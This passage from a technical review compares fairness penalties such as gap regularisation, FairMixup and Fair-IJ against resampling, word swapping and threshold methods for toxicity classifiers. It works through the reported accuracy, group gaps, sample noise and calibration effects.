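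On the training set, gap regularisation had the better trade-off for both ΔDP and ΔEO. On the test set, FairMixup was consistently better for ΔDP but only slightly better for ΔEO, so most of the support for the claim comes from ΔDP.

They then repeated the test-set comparison with the gap averaged over nine thresholds. FairMixup still had the best trade-off for demographic parity, but the two penalties were about equal for equalized odds, with FairMixup ahead only where the gap was small. Reducing the network from 200 hidden units to 50 gave the same pattern.

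The second check is harder to interpret than the first. A smaller network has less capacity to overfit, so if overfitting explains FairMixup's lead, a smaller network should reduce it. Chuang and Mroueh saw no significant change in performance. This may mean that something else contributes to the lead, or that 50 hidden units are still enough to overfit.

In the ΔEO comparison, FairMixup reached a higher AP than unpenalised training. Chuang and Mroueh take this as a sign that blending generally improves accuracy on new data. If unpenalised training used ordinary batches, the rebalanced batches used with the ΔEO penalty could also explain some of the improvement.

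The FairMixup paper includes no matching training curves for the toxicity task. FairMixup's better results on comments are consistent with the overfitting explanation, but the direct evidence for it comes from census records, which have at most a few dozen inputs before encoding and are very different from text.

### What happens when few examples have group labels

In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) produced a much more extreme case of overfitting, also on the census income data. They used MinDiff, the distribution-matching penalty that Prost and colleagues had tested at Google, to reduce the difference between men's and women's false-positive rates. They computed the ordinary loss on all the training examples but the penalty only on those with a gender label.

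When every example had a label, the gap was low on both the training and the test data. When only 0.1% of them did (a few dozen people), the penalty quickly reduced the training gap to almost nothing, but the test gap kept growing during training. With so few people to match, a network can adjust their individual scores without changing how it treats everyone else. Meanwhile, the ordinary loss still rewards any use of gender, or of related features, that improves predictions.

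Stopping the training early limited this overfitting but left the classifier less accurate. With 0.1% of the labels, MinDiff did no better than a crude rule that keeps an ordinary classifier's decision with some fixed probability and otherwise assigns the favourable outcome. Ţifrea and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the ordinary loss first, then used the penalty to train a small correction to its scores. This method reached similarly small gaps with fewer errors.

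This result does not apply directly to the toxicity experiment, which used a different penalty from MinDiff and had a group label for every training comment. Ţifrea and colleagues point out that performance did not drop catastrophically in an earlier study with labels on 10% of the data. For ΔDP, which compares all comments about one group with all comments about the other, thousands of labelled comments should be enough to avoid such a severe failure.

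### The shortage of toxic comments about Asian people

ΔEO is more vulnerable, because half of it depends on toxic comments alone. Chuang and Mroueh don't give the size of each group. If half of the 22,835 comments mention Asian people, about 730 of those are toxic; if a quarter do, about 365 are. A test set containing a fifth of the data would have between about 73 and 146 toxic comments mentioning Asian people.

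With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average score for so few comments has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04. Small differences in ΔEO between two methods could therefore be due to chance in any one split. Repeating the experiment on ten random splits averages out some of this noise, but all ten draw on the same few hundred toxic comments. The methods might rank differently on comments collected at another time or from other sites.

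The shortage also affects training. Each batch of 200 for the ΔEO penalty contains 50 toxic comments about Asian people. On the more generous assumption, and with 60% of the data used for training, these are drawn from about 440 comments. By the time the program has processed as many comments as the training set contains, it has used each of the 440 about eight times and the average harmless comment less than once. A network trained on the same toxic comments so often can learn their scores individually.

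*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for adjusting classifiers by group, describes how a text classifier can fit its training set so well that it makes no errors there. Gaps in error rates are then zero on the training data, even if they are not zero on new data. If the scores also reach 0 and 1, the ΔEO penalty is zero too and has no effect. The ΔDP penalty would still have an effect, because the base rates differ.

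The ΔEO version of FairMixup could also remain active. It follows one path from toxic comments about one group to toxic comments about the other, and a second path between the two groups' harmless comments. Even if both ends of the first path score 1, the blends between them may score lower, and that dip adds to the penalty. This could be one reason FairMixup did better than gap regularisation on ΔEO for the comments, if the network fitted its training set closely enough for the ordinary gap penalty to fade.

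## Gap regularisation on a frozen BERT: comments mentioning Muslims

Chuang and Mroueh published their toxicity results only as curves. Sattigeri and colleagues reported exact figures for gap regularisation on the same data from a 2022 experiment, in which they compared it with their own method, Fair-IJ.

One group is the comments that raters marked as mentioning Muslims, and the other is all remaining comments, including those that mention no identity. The grouping follows *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks in which a majority of raters decides whether a comment mentions a group. Of the 133,782 comments in its test set, 6,982 mention Muslims, and 1,627 of those (23.3%) are toxic, compared with about 8% of Civil Comments as a whole. If the toxicity rate among the other test comments is close to 8%, a perfect filter would have a ΔDP of about 0.15.

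Sattigeri and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the classifier on top of it. The linear version has a single layer, and the non-linear one also has hidden layers of 768 and 128 units. They trained separate classifiers for the ΔEO and ΔDP penalties. Their main results use λ = 1.

| Classifier | Training | Balanced accuracy, ΔEO test (%) | ΔEO | Balanced accuracy, ΔDP test (%) | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
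| Linear | Unpenalised | 57.3 | 0.314 | 58.4 | 0.246 |
| Linear | Gap penalty | 57.9 | 0.133 | 57.5 | 0.185 |
| Linear | Fair-IJ | 58.6 | 0.125 | 57.1 | 0.011 |
| Non-linear | Unpenalised | 59.3 | 0.326 | 59.3 | 0.261 |
| Non-linear | Gap penalty | 59.1 | 0.144 | 58.2 | 0.054 |
| Non-linear | Fair-IJ | 59.8 | 0.126 | 58.6 | 0.008 |

With the non-linear classifier, balanced accuracy fell by 0.11 points for each 0.1 the penalty cut from ΔEO, and by 0.53 points for each 0.1 it cut from ΔDP. With the linear classifier, balanced accuracy fell by 1.5 points per 0.1 cut from ΔDP, but appears to have risen by 0.33 points per 0.1 cut from ΔEO.

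That gain is probably a misprint. Unpenalised training is the same whichever gap the researcher measures afterwards, so the linear classifier should start with the same balanced accuracy in both tests, as the non-linear one does. The paper's appendix gives 58.4% for both. From that figure, the ΔEO penalty lowered the linear classifier's balanced accuracy by 0.5 points.

### Two penalty weights in the appendix

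The appendix reports averages over five training runs at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1. The last column below gives the drop from unpenalised training, which scored 58.4% with the linear classifier and 59.3% with the non-linear one.

| Classifier and gap | λ | Balanced accuracy (%) | Remaining gap | Points lost per 0.1 of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ΔEO | 0.2 | 58.3 | 0.198 | 0.09 |
| Linear, ΔEO | 1 | 57.9 | 0.144 | 0.29 |
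| Linear, ΔDP | 0.2 | 58.3 | 0.149 | 0.10 |
| Linear, ΔDP | 1 | 56.9 | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| Non-linear, ΔEO | 0.2 | 59.0 | 0.166 | 0.19 |
| Non-linear, ΔEO | 1 | 57.9 | 0.144 | 0.77 |
| Non-linear, ΔDP | 0.2 | 58.8 | 0.136 | 0.40 |
| Non-linear, ΔDP | 1 | 58.2 | 0.054 | 0.53 |

The smaller λ closed between 37% and 49% of each gap and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. The larger λ closed between 54% and 79% and lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. In all four cases, accuracy fell faster over the later part of the gap's closing than over the first part, as in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment.

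Only one of the four appendix results at λ = 1 matches the main table exactly. The largest difference is in the linear classifier's ΔDP, which is 0.185 in the main table and 0.071 in the appendix. The reason is unclear. The appendix figures are the better guide because they include the number of runs and a standard deviation.

Some of those standard deviations are large, such as the 0.067 on the non-linear classifier's ΔEO of 0.144 at λ = 1. For balanced accuracy, the appendix seems to mix percentages with fractions, giving 58.4 ± 0.229 for unpenalised training but 56.9 ± 0.016 for the linear ΔDP penalty. If 0.016 is a fraction, it equals 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.5-point drop under the penalty.

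The appendix also shows that testing a penalty at a single λ can make it look ineffective when it would narrow the gap at another. The example is a penalty based on the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, the highest correlation obtainable between any transformation of the score and any transformation of the group label. At λ = 0.2, this penalty reduced the linear classifier's ΔEO from 0.314 to 0.209, with balanced accuracy at 56.9%. At λ = 1, ΔEO was 0.372, higher than with no penalty, and balanced accuracy fell to 53.0%.

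### A small loss from a low starting point

Since chance is 50%, a classifier at 59.3% can lose only 9.3 points before it is no better than guessing. The share of toxic comments it catches exceeds the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags by twice that margin, or 18.6 points. For example, it might catch 21% of the toxic comments and flag 2.4% of the harmless ones, a performance few sites would want to rely on.

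A loss of one point is therefore more than a tenth of the classifier's margin above 50%. To judge whether the smaller gap justifies that loss, suppose a site keeps the unpenalised filter but cancels half of its flags at random. This halves every flagging rate, and therefore also halves ΔDP and ΔEO on decisions and the margin above 50%. Ţifrea and colleagues used essentially this crude rule as a comparison. It closes any given share of the gap by giving up the same share of the margin.

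Closing 79% of the non-linear classifier's ΔDP by cancelling flags would lower accuracy by 7.4 points, while the gap penalty lowered it by 1.1. Closing 56% of its ΔEO by cancelling flags would lower accuracy by 5.2 points, while the appendix reports a drop of 1.4 points with the penalty. The penalty therefore did more than make the filter flag fewer comments, since it narrowed both gaps with much less loss of accuracy.

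It is much less certain that a good filter would get the same trade-off between accuracy and group gaps. In *WILDS*, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly classified 80.7% of the harmless comments mentioning Muslims and 72.1% of the toxic ones, a balanced accuracy of 76.4% within that group. Its training adjusted all of its weights and balanced the losses on toxic and harmless comments. The models in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* had a similar advantage, since their training also adjusted every weight and used rebalanced data. The BERT-type models caught about nine in ten of the positive labels, but only about a third of their flags were correct.

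Rebalancing alone can account for part of this difference. When *WILDS* sampled toxic and harmless comments equally, DistilBERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. The frozen classifiers may likewise rank comments reasonably well but give few toxic ones a score above 0.5. In that case, lowering the threshold would raise their balanced accuracy and probably change their gaps. Sattigeri and colleagues did not report average precision, which would have shown whether the problem was poor ranking or a badly placed threshold.

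For ΔDP, base rates set a floor on summed error, here about 15 points, which is a specific reason to expect a better filter to lose more accuracy. A filter that never flags anything has a summed error of about 31 points. The frozen classifiers are probably closer to 31 than to 15, so the floor does not require them to make new errors.

The floor doesn't apply to ΔEO, but better training alone does not seem to remove that gap. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained all of BERT's weights on the Jigsaw data and measured an equalized odds gap of 0.20 for comments mentioning Muslims. They report the larger of the two differences, whereas ΔEO here is their sum, so the equivalent ΔEO would be between 0.20 and 0.40. The frozen classifiers' 0.31 and 0.33 fall within that range. When Baldini, Wei and colleagues adjusted the scores after training to close the gap for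 comments about any religion, their measure of the gap for comments mentioning Muslims fell to 0.11.

Closing one group's gap can also leave others open. Baldini and colleagues note that they did not examine what happens to other groups when a developer corrects for only one, and the same question applies to a penalty that compares Muslims with everyone else. Classifiers do worse on comments mentioning some other groups than on those mentioning Muslims. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier was right about 60.1% of harmless comments mentioning Muslims and only 44.0% of those mentioning Black people.

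### How Fair-IJ edits a trained classifier

Fair-IJ starts from a classifier that has already finished ordinary training. It estimates how much each training comment contributes to the group gap on a separate validation set:

influence = −(slope of the gap) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the comment's loss).

Both slopes are with respect to the classifier's weights, and H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average loss varies as the weights change. A positive influence means the comment widens the gap. For instance, a toxic comment about Muslims may have raised the weights on features that also appear in harmless comments about Muslims. Fair-IJ picks the comments with the highest influence and, for each one, adds H⁻¹ times the slope of its loss to the weights, up to a scaling factor. This approximates retraining without those comments and takes far less time.

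The approximation assumes that the effect of dropping comments is linear, so it becomes less accurate as more are dropped. Sattigeri and colleagues tried 40 cut-offs, up to 2,000 comments, which is less than 1% of the training set. The formula uses group labels only to measure the gap, so it needs them only for the validation comments, whereas gap regularisation needs them for the training comments.

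In the main table, Fair-IJ beat the penalty on both measures in three of the four comparisons:

- **Linear, ΔEO:** the gap was 0.125 rather than 0.133, and balanced accuracy was 0.7 points higher.
- **Linear, ΔDP:** the gap was 0.011 rather than 0.185, but balanced accuracy was 0.4 points lower. Against the appendix result for the penalty, Fair-IJ was better on both.
- **Non-linear, ΔEO:** the gap was 0.126 rather than 0.144, and balanced accuracy was 0.7 points higher.
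- **Non-linear, ΔDP:** the gap was 0.008 rather than 0.054, and balanced accuracy was 0.4 points higher.

The differences in ΔEO are too small to mean much. Baldini and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move their equalized odds gap by up to 0.05 on the Jigsaw data. Fair-IJ's lead on ΔDP is more convincing, but the tuning favoured Fair-IJ. Sattigeri and colleagues searched its 40 cut-offs and seven scaling factors for the smallest gap on the validation set. They ran the penalty at two values of λ and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. A λ of 3 or 5 might have brought ΔDP down to 0.01 as well, with an unknown loss of accuracy.

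Fair-IJ can also reduce accuracy substantially. Sattigeri and colleagues applied it to T5, a larger language model that they had adapted to the task by training a few artificial tokens added to every comment. With four such tokens, ΔEO fell from 0.150 to 0.019, but balanced accuracy fell from 59.9% to 52.8%. Cancelling 87% of the flags at random would have narrowed the gap by the same amount and left balanced accuracy at 51.3%, only 1.5 points lower than with Fair-IJ. With the same setup on BERT, balanced accuracy fell by just 1.5 points, from 57.5% to 56.0%, as ΔEO fell from 0.360 to 0.102.

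Later work has not settled how well influence methods suit text. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar scores to give harmful training examples less weight, then retrains the classifier. The better of its two versions cut the gap by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and measure, but all seven datasets were tables of records. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for text. Removing up to 10% of a language model's training data, chosen by standard influence scores, reduced the toxicity of its output by at most 10%. That test retrained the whole model from scratch, a much larger change than editing the small classifier on top of a frozen BERT.

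### FairMixup on income and insurance records

Sattigeri and colleagues compared FairMixup with Fair-IJ on two datasets, Adult and Coverage, but did not run FairMixup on the comments. Adult is census income data, and they used gender as the group. Coverage is used to predict whether a person has public health insurance, and they used 2014 records of Black and white Californians. The classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

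These results are again reported only as curves. Fair-IJ reached smaller gaps than FairMixup and the other methods on both datasets. Training with FairMixup, starting from a classifier that Fair-IJ had already edited, often gave a better trade-off than FairMixup alone.

In their review of earlier work, Sattigeri and colleagues write that methods of this kind, including FairMixup, are sensitive to the penalty weight and "can sacrifice too much accuracy", but they give no figures for FairMixup there. Their own runs on comments support the claim about sensitivity for the correlation penalty, which worked at λ = 0.2 and failed at λ = 1. The gap penalty never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points in these runs, though accuracy had fewer than ten points to lose from the start.

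## Later Jigsaw benchmarks: penalties against simpler remedies

The toxicity experiments so far mostly kept BERT frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. *OxonFair* trained all of BERT's weights on Jigsaw comments, in ten passes through the data, and compared gap penalties with remedies that do not change the loss. Two of these remedies change the training data. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Word swapping uses a dictionary to exchange identity words, such as "he" for "she", so that the word by itself no longer predicts the label.

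The researchers did not run FairMixup on text and included it only in a comparison on photographs of faces, with scores taken from an earlier study.

They tested two penalties, one for demographic parity and one for equal opportunity, but gave no formula or λ for either. They cite two sources for both. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, use gap regularisation as Chuang and Mroueh defined it, with a version for equal opportunity that compares average scores among truly positive examples only. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between group membership and the classifier's raw score, before any conversion to a number between 0 and 1. With two groups,

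covariance = q(1 − q) × difference in average raw score,

where q is the share of examples in the first group. Both sources therefore penalise a difference between two averages, but on different scales. In the Oxford data on Black and Asian people, q(1 − q) is about 0.16, so the covariance version would need a λ six times as large to give the same difference in raw scores the same weight. The package page for *OxonFair* documents only the toolkit's own method, which adjusts thresholds, so the exact penalty remains uncertain.

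### Comments mentioning Black or Asian people

The researchers followed the set-up of the 2021 experiment, but their data differed. They had 16,466 comments rather than 22,835. The base rates were 29.5% for comments mentioning Black people and 9.9% for those mentioning Asian people, compared with 18.8% and 6.4% in 2021. Because the difference between the base rates is wider, reducing ΔDP conflicts more with accuracy.

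The first three columns below give their results as percentages or percentage points. The counts in the other columns follow from those scores and the group sizes. The test set had 364 toxic comments mentioning Black people, 25 mentioning Asian people, and 1,125 harmless comments.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | DEO | Toxic caught, Black | Toxic caught, Asian | Harmless flagged (approx.) |
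|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 68.9 | 72.1 | 23.7 | 232 | 10 | 275 |
| ΔDP penalty | 64.6 | 72.6 | 4.35 | 176 | 11 | 213 |
| Equal-opportunity penalty | 64.5 | 73.2 | 5.85 | 168 | 13 | 198 |
| Resampling | 67.5 | 74.4 | 5.57 | 195 | 12 | 205 |
| Word swapping | 68.2 | 76.4 | 7.65 | 188 | 11 | 168 |

The ΔDP penalty cut DEO by 82%, mostly by catching fewer toxic comments about Black people. The share caught fell from 64% to 48%, while the share for comments about Asian people rose from 40% to 44%, which is one extra comment. This is close to **levelling down**, closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The change leaves readers targeted by abuse worse off, although people whose harmless comments mention either group face fewer wrongful flags.

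The equal-opportunity penalty reversed the gap. The classifier trained with it caught 52% of the toxic comments about Asian people and 46% of those about Black people. DEO is an absolute difference, so the published figure of 5.85 doesn't show the reversal.

Resampling did better than the ΔDP penalty on every measure in the table except DEO. It caught more toxic comments about each group and flagged slightly fewer harmless ones. Word swapping caught 11 toxic comments about Asian people, the same number as the ΔDP penalty. It also caught 12 more toxic comments about Black people and flagged about 45 fewer harmless comments. Its DEO was higher than the penalty's only because it caught those 12 additional comments.

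This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ΔDP penalty, because the researchers reported only DEO and not ΔDP, the gap this penalty was meant to close.

### How accuracy can rise while balanced accuracy falls

Under the ΔDP penalty, balanced accuracy fell by 4.3 points and plain accuracy rose by 0.5. The two measures weight the same decisions differently. Write b for the share of test comments that are toxic, x for the fall in the share of toxic comments caught, and y for the rise in the share of harmless comments left alone. Then

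change in accuracy = (1 − b)y − bx,

change in balanced accuracy = (y − x)/2.

Suppose a penalty lowers the toxic catch rate by x points and raises the share of harmless comments left alone by y points. If b is the share of comments that are toxic, accuracy rises and balanced accuracy falls whenever y is smaller than x but larger than x × b/(1 − b). In the race data, b is 25.7%, so accuracy rises if y is more than about a third of x. The ΔDP penalty lowered the toxic catch rate by 14 points and raised the share of harmless comments left alone by about 5.5 points, just enough to increase accuracy. A filter that never flagged anything would have been 74.3% accurate on this test set, higher than the classifier with or without the penalty.

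The effect was much larger when the researchers grouped comments by religion (Christian, Muslim or other). Only 12.2% of these test comments were toxic.

| Training | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 42.1 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 7.33 |
| ΔDP penalty | 44.5 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 3.68 |
| Equal-opportunity penalty | 41.1 | 68.8 | 82.2 | 4.60 |
| Resampling | 39.1 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 9.67 |
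| Word swapping | 40.4 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 8.98 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't count harmless comments that the filter correctly leaves alone. With three groups, the toolkit's DEO is an average of the differences between groups.

The ΔDP penalty reduced the number of toxic comments caught from about 483 to 309, out of 648, and the number of harmless comments flagged from about 1,164 to 431. It avoided about four wrongful flags for each additional toxic comment missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missed toxic comment harms the site compared with a wrongly removed comment. The trade-off was much worse on the race data, where the penalty avoided roughly one wrongful flag for each additional toxic comment missed, and F1 fell from 53.4 to 47.4.

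Resampling and word swapping widened the religion gap, although both had narrowed the race gap. The training mix probably explains the resampling result. Making the race groups equal in size gives more weight to comments about Asian people, which are mostly harmless. This lowers the toxic share of the training data from 25.6% to 19.8%, and the resulting classifier flagged fewer comments. Making the religion groups equal gives less weight to comments mentioning Christians, the group with the lowest base rate. This raises the toxic share from 11.8% to 13.5%, and the resulting classifier flagged more comments. If this explanation is right, resampling changed DEO partly by changing how readily the classifier flagged any comment, and its success on race would not carry over to other groups.

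### Twenty-five comments and thirteen tweets

A catch rate estimated from n toxic comments has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 10 points for the 25 toxic comments about Asian people (√(0.25/25) = 0.10) and 2.6 points for the 364 about Black people. The difference between the two rates therefore has a standard error of just over 10 points, and catching one more toxic comment about Asian people moves the gap by 4 points.

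The unpenalised gap of 23.7 points is a little more than twice its standard error, so the gap was probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gaps after the various remedies, between 4.35 and 7.65 points, are too close to rank. All the methods classified the same test comments, which removes some of the noise from the comparisons. Even so, every method in the race table caught between 10 and 13 of the 25. The fall in the catch rate for Black people is much better established because it involves 56 comments.

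The researchers also used tweets collected for hate-speech detection by Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*. These tweets are grouped by the writer's gender rather than by the people mentioned, and the genders were inferred, not self-reported. The main comparison used Polish tweets. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 1,446 tweets, including 172 hateful tweets from one gender and 13 from the other.

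| Training | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | DEO | Caught of 172 | Caught of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 63.2 | 89.8 | 21.4 | 50 | 1 |
| ΔDP penalty | 61.7 | 89.5 | 17.9 | 44 | 1 |
| Equal-opportunity penalty | 59.6 | 89.1 | 13.2 | 36 | 1 |
| Resampling | 62.1 | 89.5 | 19.1 | 46 | 1 |
| Word swapping | 64.4 | 89.8 | 16.0 | 54 | 2 |

Both penalties levelled down completely, catching fewer hateful tweets from the first gender and no more from the second. Word swapping looks like the only remedy that narrowed the gap while helping both groups, but this depends on one tweet. If word swapping had caught one of the 13 instead of two, its DEO would have been 23.7, a wider gap than with no remedy.

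The researchers picked Polish because its DEO was the highest of the five languages in the corpus, which adds to the problem. When gaps are this noisy, the largest one is likely to be an overestimate, and a second classifier trained without any remedy might well show a smaller gap. The English test set had more than a thousand hateful tweets from each gender, and the starting gap for English was only 5.1 points.

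### The FFB runs, where λ did not move the gap

For the Jigsaw part of their benchmark, Han and colleagues followed the 2021 set-up, returning to a frozen BERT, and repeated the training ten times. Their unpenalised classifier had an accuracy of 68.1% and an AP of 74.0%. The table gives its gaps in percentage points, except for the p-rule, which is the lower group's flagging rate as a percentage of the higher group's.

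| Groups | ΔDP on decisions | Threshold-averaged gap | p-rule (%) | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8.17 ± 3.35 | 4.41 ± 1.34 | 83.11 ± 5.39 | 4.90 ± 3.94 |
| Race | 4.56 ± 2.28 | 1.74 ± 0.52 | 90.25 ± 4.85 | 3.13 ± 2.26 |

For text, Han and colleagues plotted trade-offs between fairness and accuracy for the ΔDP penalty, the prejudice remover and HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion). The prejudice remover penalises the information that predictions carry about the group. HSIC is a kernel-based measure of any dependence between predictions and group. Across the whole benchmark, HSIC had the best overall trade-off, especially on tabular data. On text, they report that fairness and accuracy typically traded off against each other, but they give no table of results for the penalised models.

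They tried the ΔDP penalty at 14 values of λ, from 0.2 to 4. On most of their tabular and image data, larger values produced smaller gaps. In the appendix on Jigsaw, they report that changing the penalty weight affected the p-rule but not ΔDP or the threshold-averaged gap. The figure's caption nonetheless repeats the general finding that larger values usually improve fairness.

The p-rule is a ratio, so it can improve while the difference between two groups' flag rates stays the same. A filter that flags 40% of one group's comments and 48% of the other's has a difference of 8 points and a p-rule of 83%. If it flags 60% and 68%, the difference is still 8 points but the p-rule is 88%. A penalty could therefore appear to work by this measure only because the classifier flags more comments from both groups. Han and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

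Another possible reason for the lack of response is that the gap was already small. With a ΔDP of 4.56 points and a standard deviation of 2.28, a real reduction could go unnoticed. In Sattigeri and colleagues' experiment on comments mentioning Muslims, also with a frozen BERT, ΔDP started at about 25 points and fell clearly. The choice of groups may matter too, but the benchmark's description of the Jigsaw data is a copy of its entry for celebrity photographs, so it doesn't specify which racial groups the test compared.

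### Thresholds chosen on held-out data

The Oxford researchers' own method leaves the classifier's scores unchanged and picks a separate threshold for each group, using validation data held out from training. It sorts each group's comments by score and keeps a running count of toxic and harmless ones, which gives the number of correct and wrong decisions at every possible threshold. The user chooses a goal, such as the highest balanced accuracy, and a limit, such as a DEO below 5 points. The method then tries combinations of thresholds across the groups and returns the best one that meets the limit.

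A comment filter usually has no group label for a new comment. The researchers therefore trained BERT with two outputs, f to predict toxicity and g to predict the group. The filter flags a comment when f − t·g is at least zero, where t holds the chosen thresholds. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal numbers, so a single output with weights w_f − t·w_g can replace them. The resulting network is the same size as an ordinary classifier and needs only the comment's text as input.

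These weights resemble the solution to Chuang and Mroueh's simplified problem, in which the gap penalty subtracts a multiple of the group direction from the label direction. The main difference is that the Oxford method chooses the multiple using held-out data, while the gap penalty determines it during training.

The results depended heavily on the goal. When the goal was balanced accuracy, with a 5-point limit on DEO, the filter reached a balanced accuracy of 68.5% and a DEO of 0.41 for race. It caught 68% of toxic comments about each group, more than the unpenalised classifier had caught for either, but it also flagged about 354 harmless comments, up from 275, and accuracy fell to 68.5%. When the goal was accuracy, the filter reached 77.7% accuracy and a DEO of 2.10, but it caught only about a quarter of toxic comments in each group.

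On religion, thresholds tuned for balanced accuracy cut DEO from 7.33 to 4.78 and kept balanced accuracy at 74.2%, five points higher than with the ΔDP penalty. Thresholds tuned for F1 gave a balanced accuracy of 69.5%, an accuracy of 85.0% and a DEO of 3.79. The ΔDP penalty's results were within about half a point of these on all three measures, so much of the penalty's effect on this classifier may have been equivalent to raising its threshold. A developer could test this by lowering the penalised classifier's threshold and checking whether balanced accuracy recovers.

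The near-zero gap on race is partly luck. When the researchers repeated the balanced-accuracy test with each comment's true group instead of a predicted one, DEO was 20.5, although better information should not make the method worse. The filter caught 13 of the 25 toxic comments about Asian people, down from 17. The validation set had only 61 such comments, so a gap below 5 points there is weak evidence of a small gap elsewhere. Because of sampling error in both sets, the difference between the validation and test gaps has a standard error of about 12 points. The researchers conclude that a shortage of positive examples limited their text results more than errors in predicting the group did.

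### Can a penalty control errors that the model no longer makes?

The researchers argue that large models need held-out data, because gaps in error rates vanish on a training set that the network has memorised. They showed this on census income data with Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit. A decision tree trained to equalise catch rates had perfect accuracy and a DEO of zero on its training data, but a DEO of 8.8 points on the test data. Choosing thresholds on held-out data reduced the test DEO to 1.1 points and left accuracy unchanged at 81%. They conclude that, for high-capacity models, methods for controlling error gaps "that do not use held-out validation data can not work".

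Their own text results don't support so strong a conclusion. The equal-opportunity penalty, computed on training data, reduced DEO on new comments or tweets in all three comparisons. A penalty can influence a network before the network has memorised its examples, and a penalty on average scores stays active until the groups' average scores match. The ΔDP penalty keeps working even after memorisation, because the base rates differ. But the counts suggest that the penalties worked largely by making the classifier flag less, which carries over to new data more easily than a real improvement for the worse-served group.

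Setting aside data to choose thresholds leaves less for training and testing. A developer with 332 toxic comments about Asian people in total has to divide them among all three uses. According to the package page for *OxonFair*, when the validation set is much smaller than the training set, reusing the training set may give a more reliable result, at least for simple classifiers on data with few features.

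Penalties also avoid explicitly predicting someone's group at decision time. Zafar and colleagues designed their method this way because anti-discrimination law in many countries treats a decision based on someone's group as unfair treatment, even when it is meant to equalise outcomes. The Oxford researchers acknowledge that their toolkit uses "a form of positive discrimination" and may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons in many settings, but add that other fairness methods may be doing the same. A network trained with a penalty can learn to infer the group internally and adjust its scores, even without a group label.

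Zafar and colleagues also offer a way to avoid guessing at λ. In their second formulation, the developer chooses by what percentage the training loss may exceed its unpenalised value, and the method finds the smallest covariance within that limit. It is guaranteed to find the best solution for simple classifiers such as logistic regression, but not for BERT.

Separate thresholds don't reliably close every kind of gap either. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments and used validation data to choose a threshold for each identity that would bring its overall error rate close to that of comments mentioning no identity. The difference barely changed for comments mentioning white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for those mentioning Muslims. Surana attributes this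 to harmless comments that score as high as toxic ones, which no threshold can separate. Correcting such mistakes requires changing the scores, which a penalty could do.

### What rebalancing does to calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Moderators rely on calibration when they remove high-scoring comments automatically and send uncertain ones to a person. Surana tested how rebalancing affects calibration, using weights rather than repeated comments. Giving a comment a weight of four in the loss has the same average effect as including it four times in the data. Unlike the Oxford resampling, Surana's weights balanced combinations of identity and label, so they also gave toxic comments far more influence.

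Rebalancing improved the ranking of harmless comments that mention an identity. The chance that a toxic comment mentioning no identity outscored a harmless one mentioning white people rose from 78.0% to 88.4%, and the same measure improved for all seven other identities. The overall ranking score fell slightly, from 0.940 to 0.926.

Calibration got worse. Surana measured calibration error by sorting scores into 15 bands and averaging the difference between predicted and actual frequencies. The table shows how much larger this error was for each group than for comments mentioning no identity.

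| Comments mentioning | Ordinary training | Rebalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.077 | 0.232 |
| Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 |
| Muslims | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.087 | 0.153 |

Small groups show some calibration error by chance, because each band contains few comments. Only 146 test comments mentioned Black people, compared with 18,217 that mentioned no identity, so the gaps under ordinary training are probably overstated. Chance is less likely to explain why the gap nearly tripled after rebalancing, since both classifiers scored the same comments.

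The average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Most of these comments had become safer, while a minority were now at risk of automatic removal. A gap computed from average scores would not show the rise in high scores.

Surana did not test a gap penalty, but a ΔDP penalty must also damage calibration if it narrows the gap enough. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate within each group, so their ΔDP equals the difference in base rates, which is 0.196 in the Oxford race data. Reducing ΔDP to zero there would require the two groups' calibration errors to add up to at least 0.196, however well the classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

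## Penalising differences in error: occupation, sentiment and toxic speech

A method closely related to gap regularisation penalises differences between groups in error rather than in average score. The penalty increases with the difference between the classifier's losses on the two groups. A perfect classifier has no loss on either group, so it incurs no penalty, even when the groups' base rates differ.

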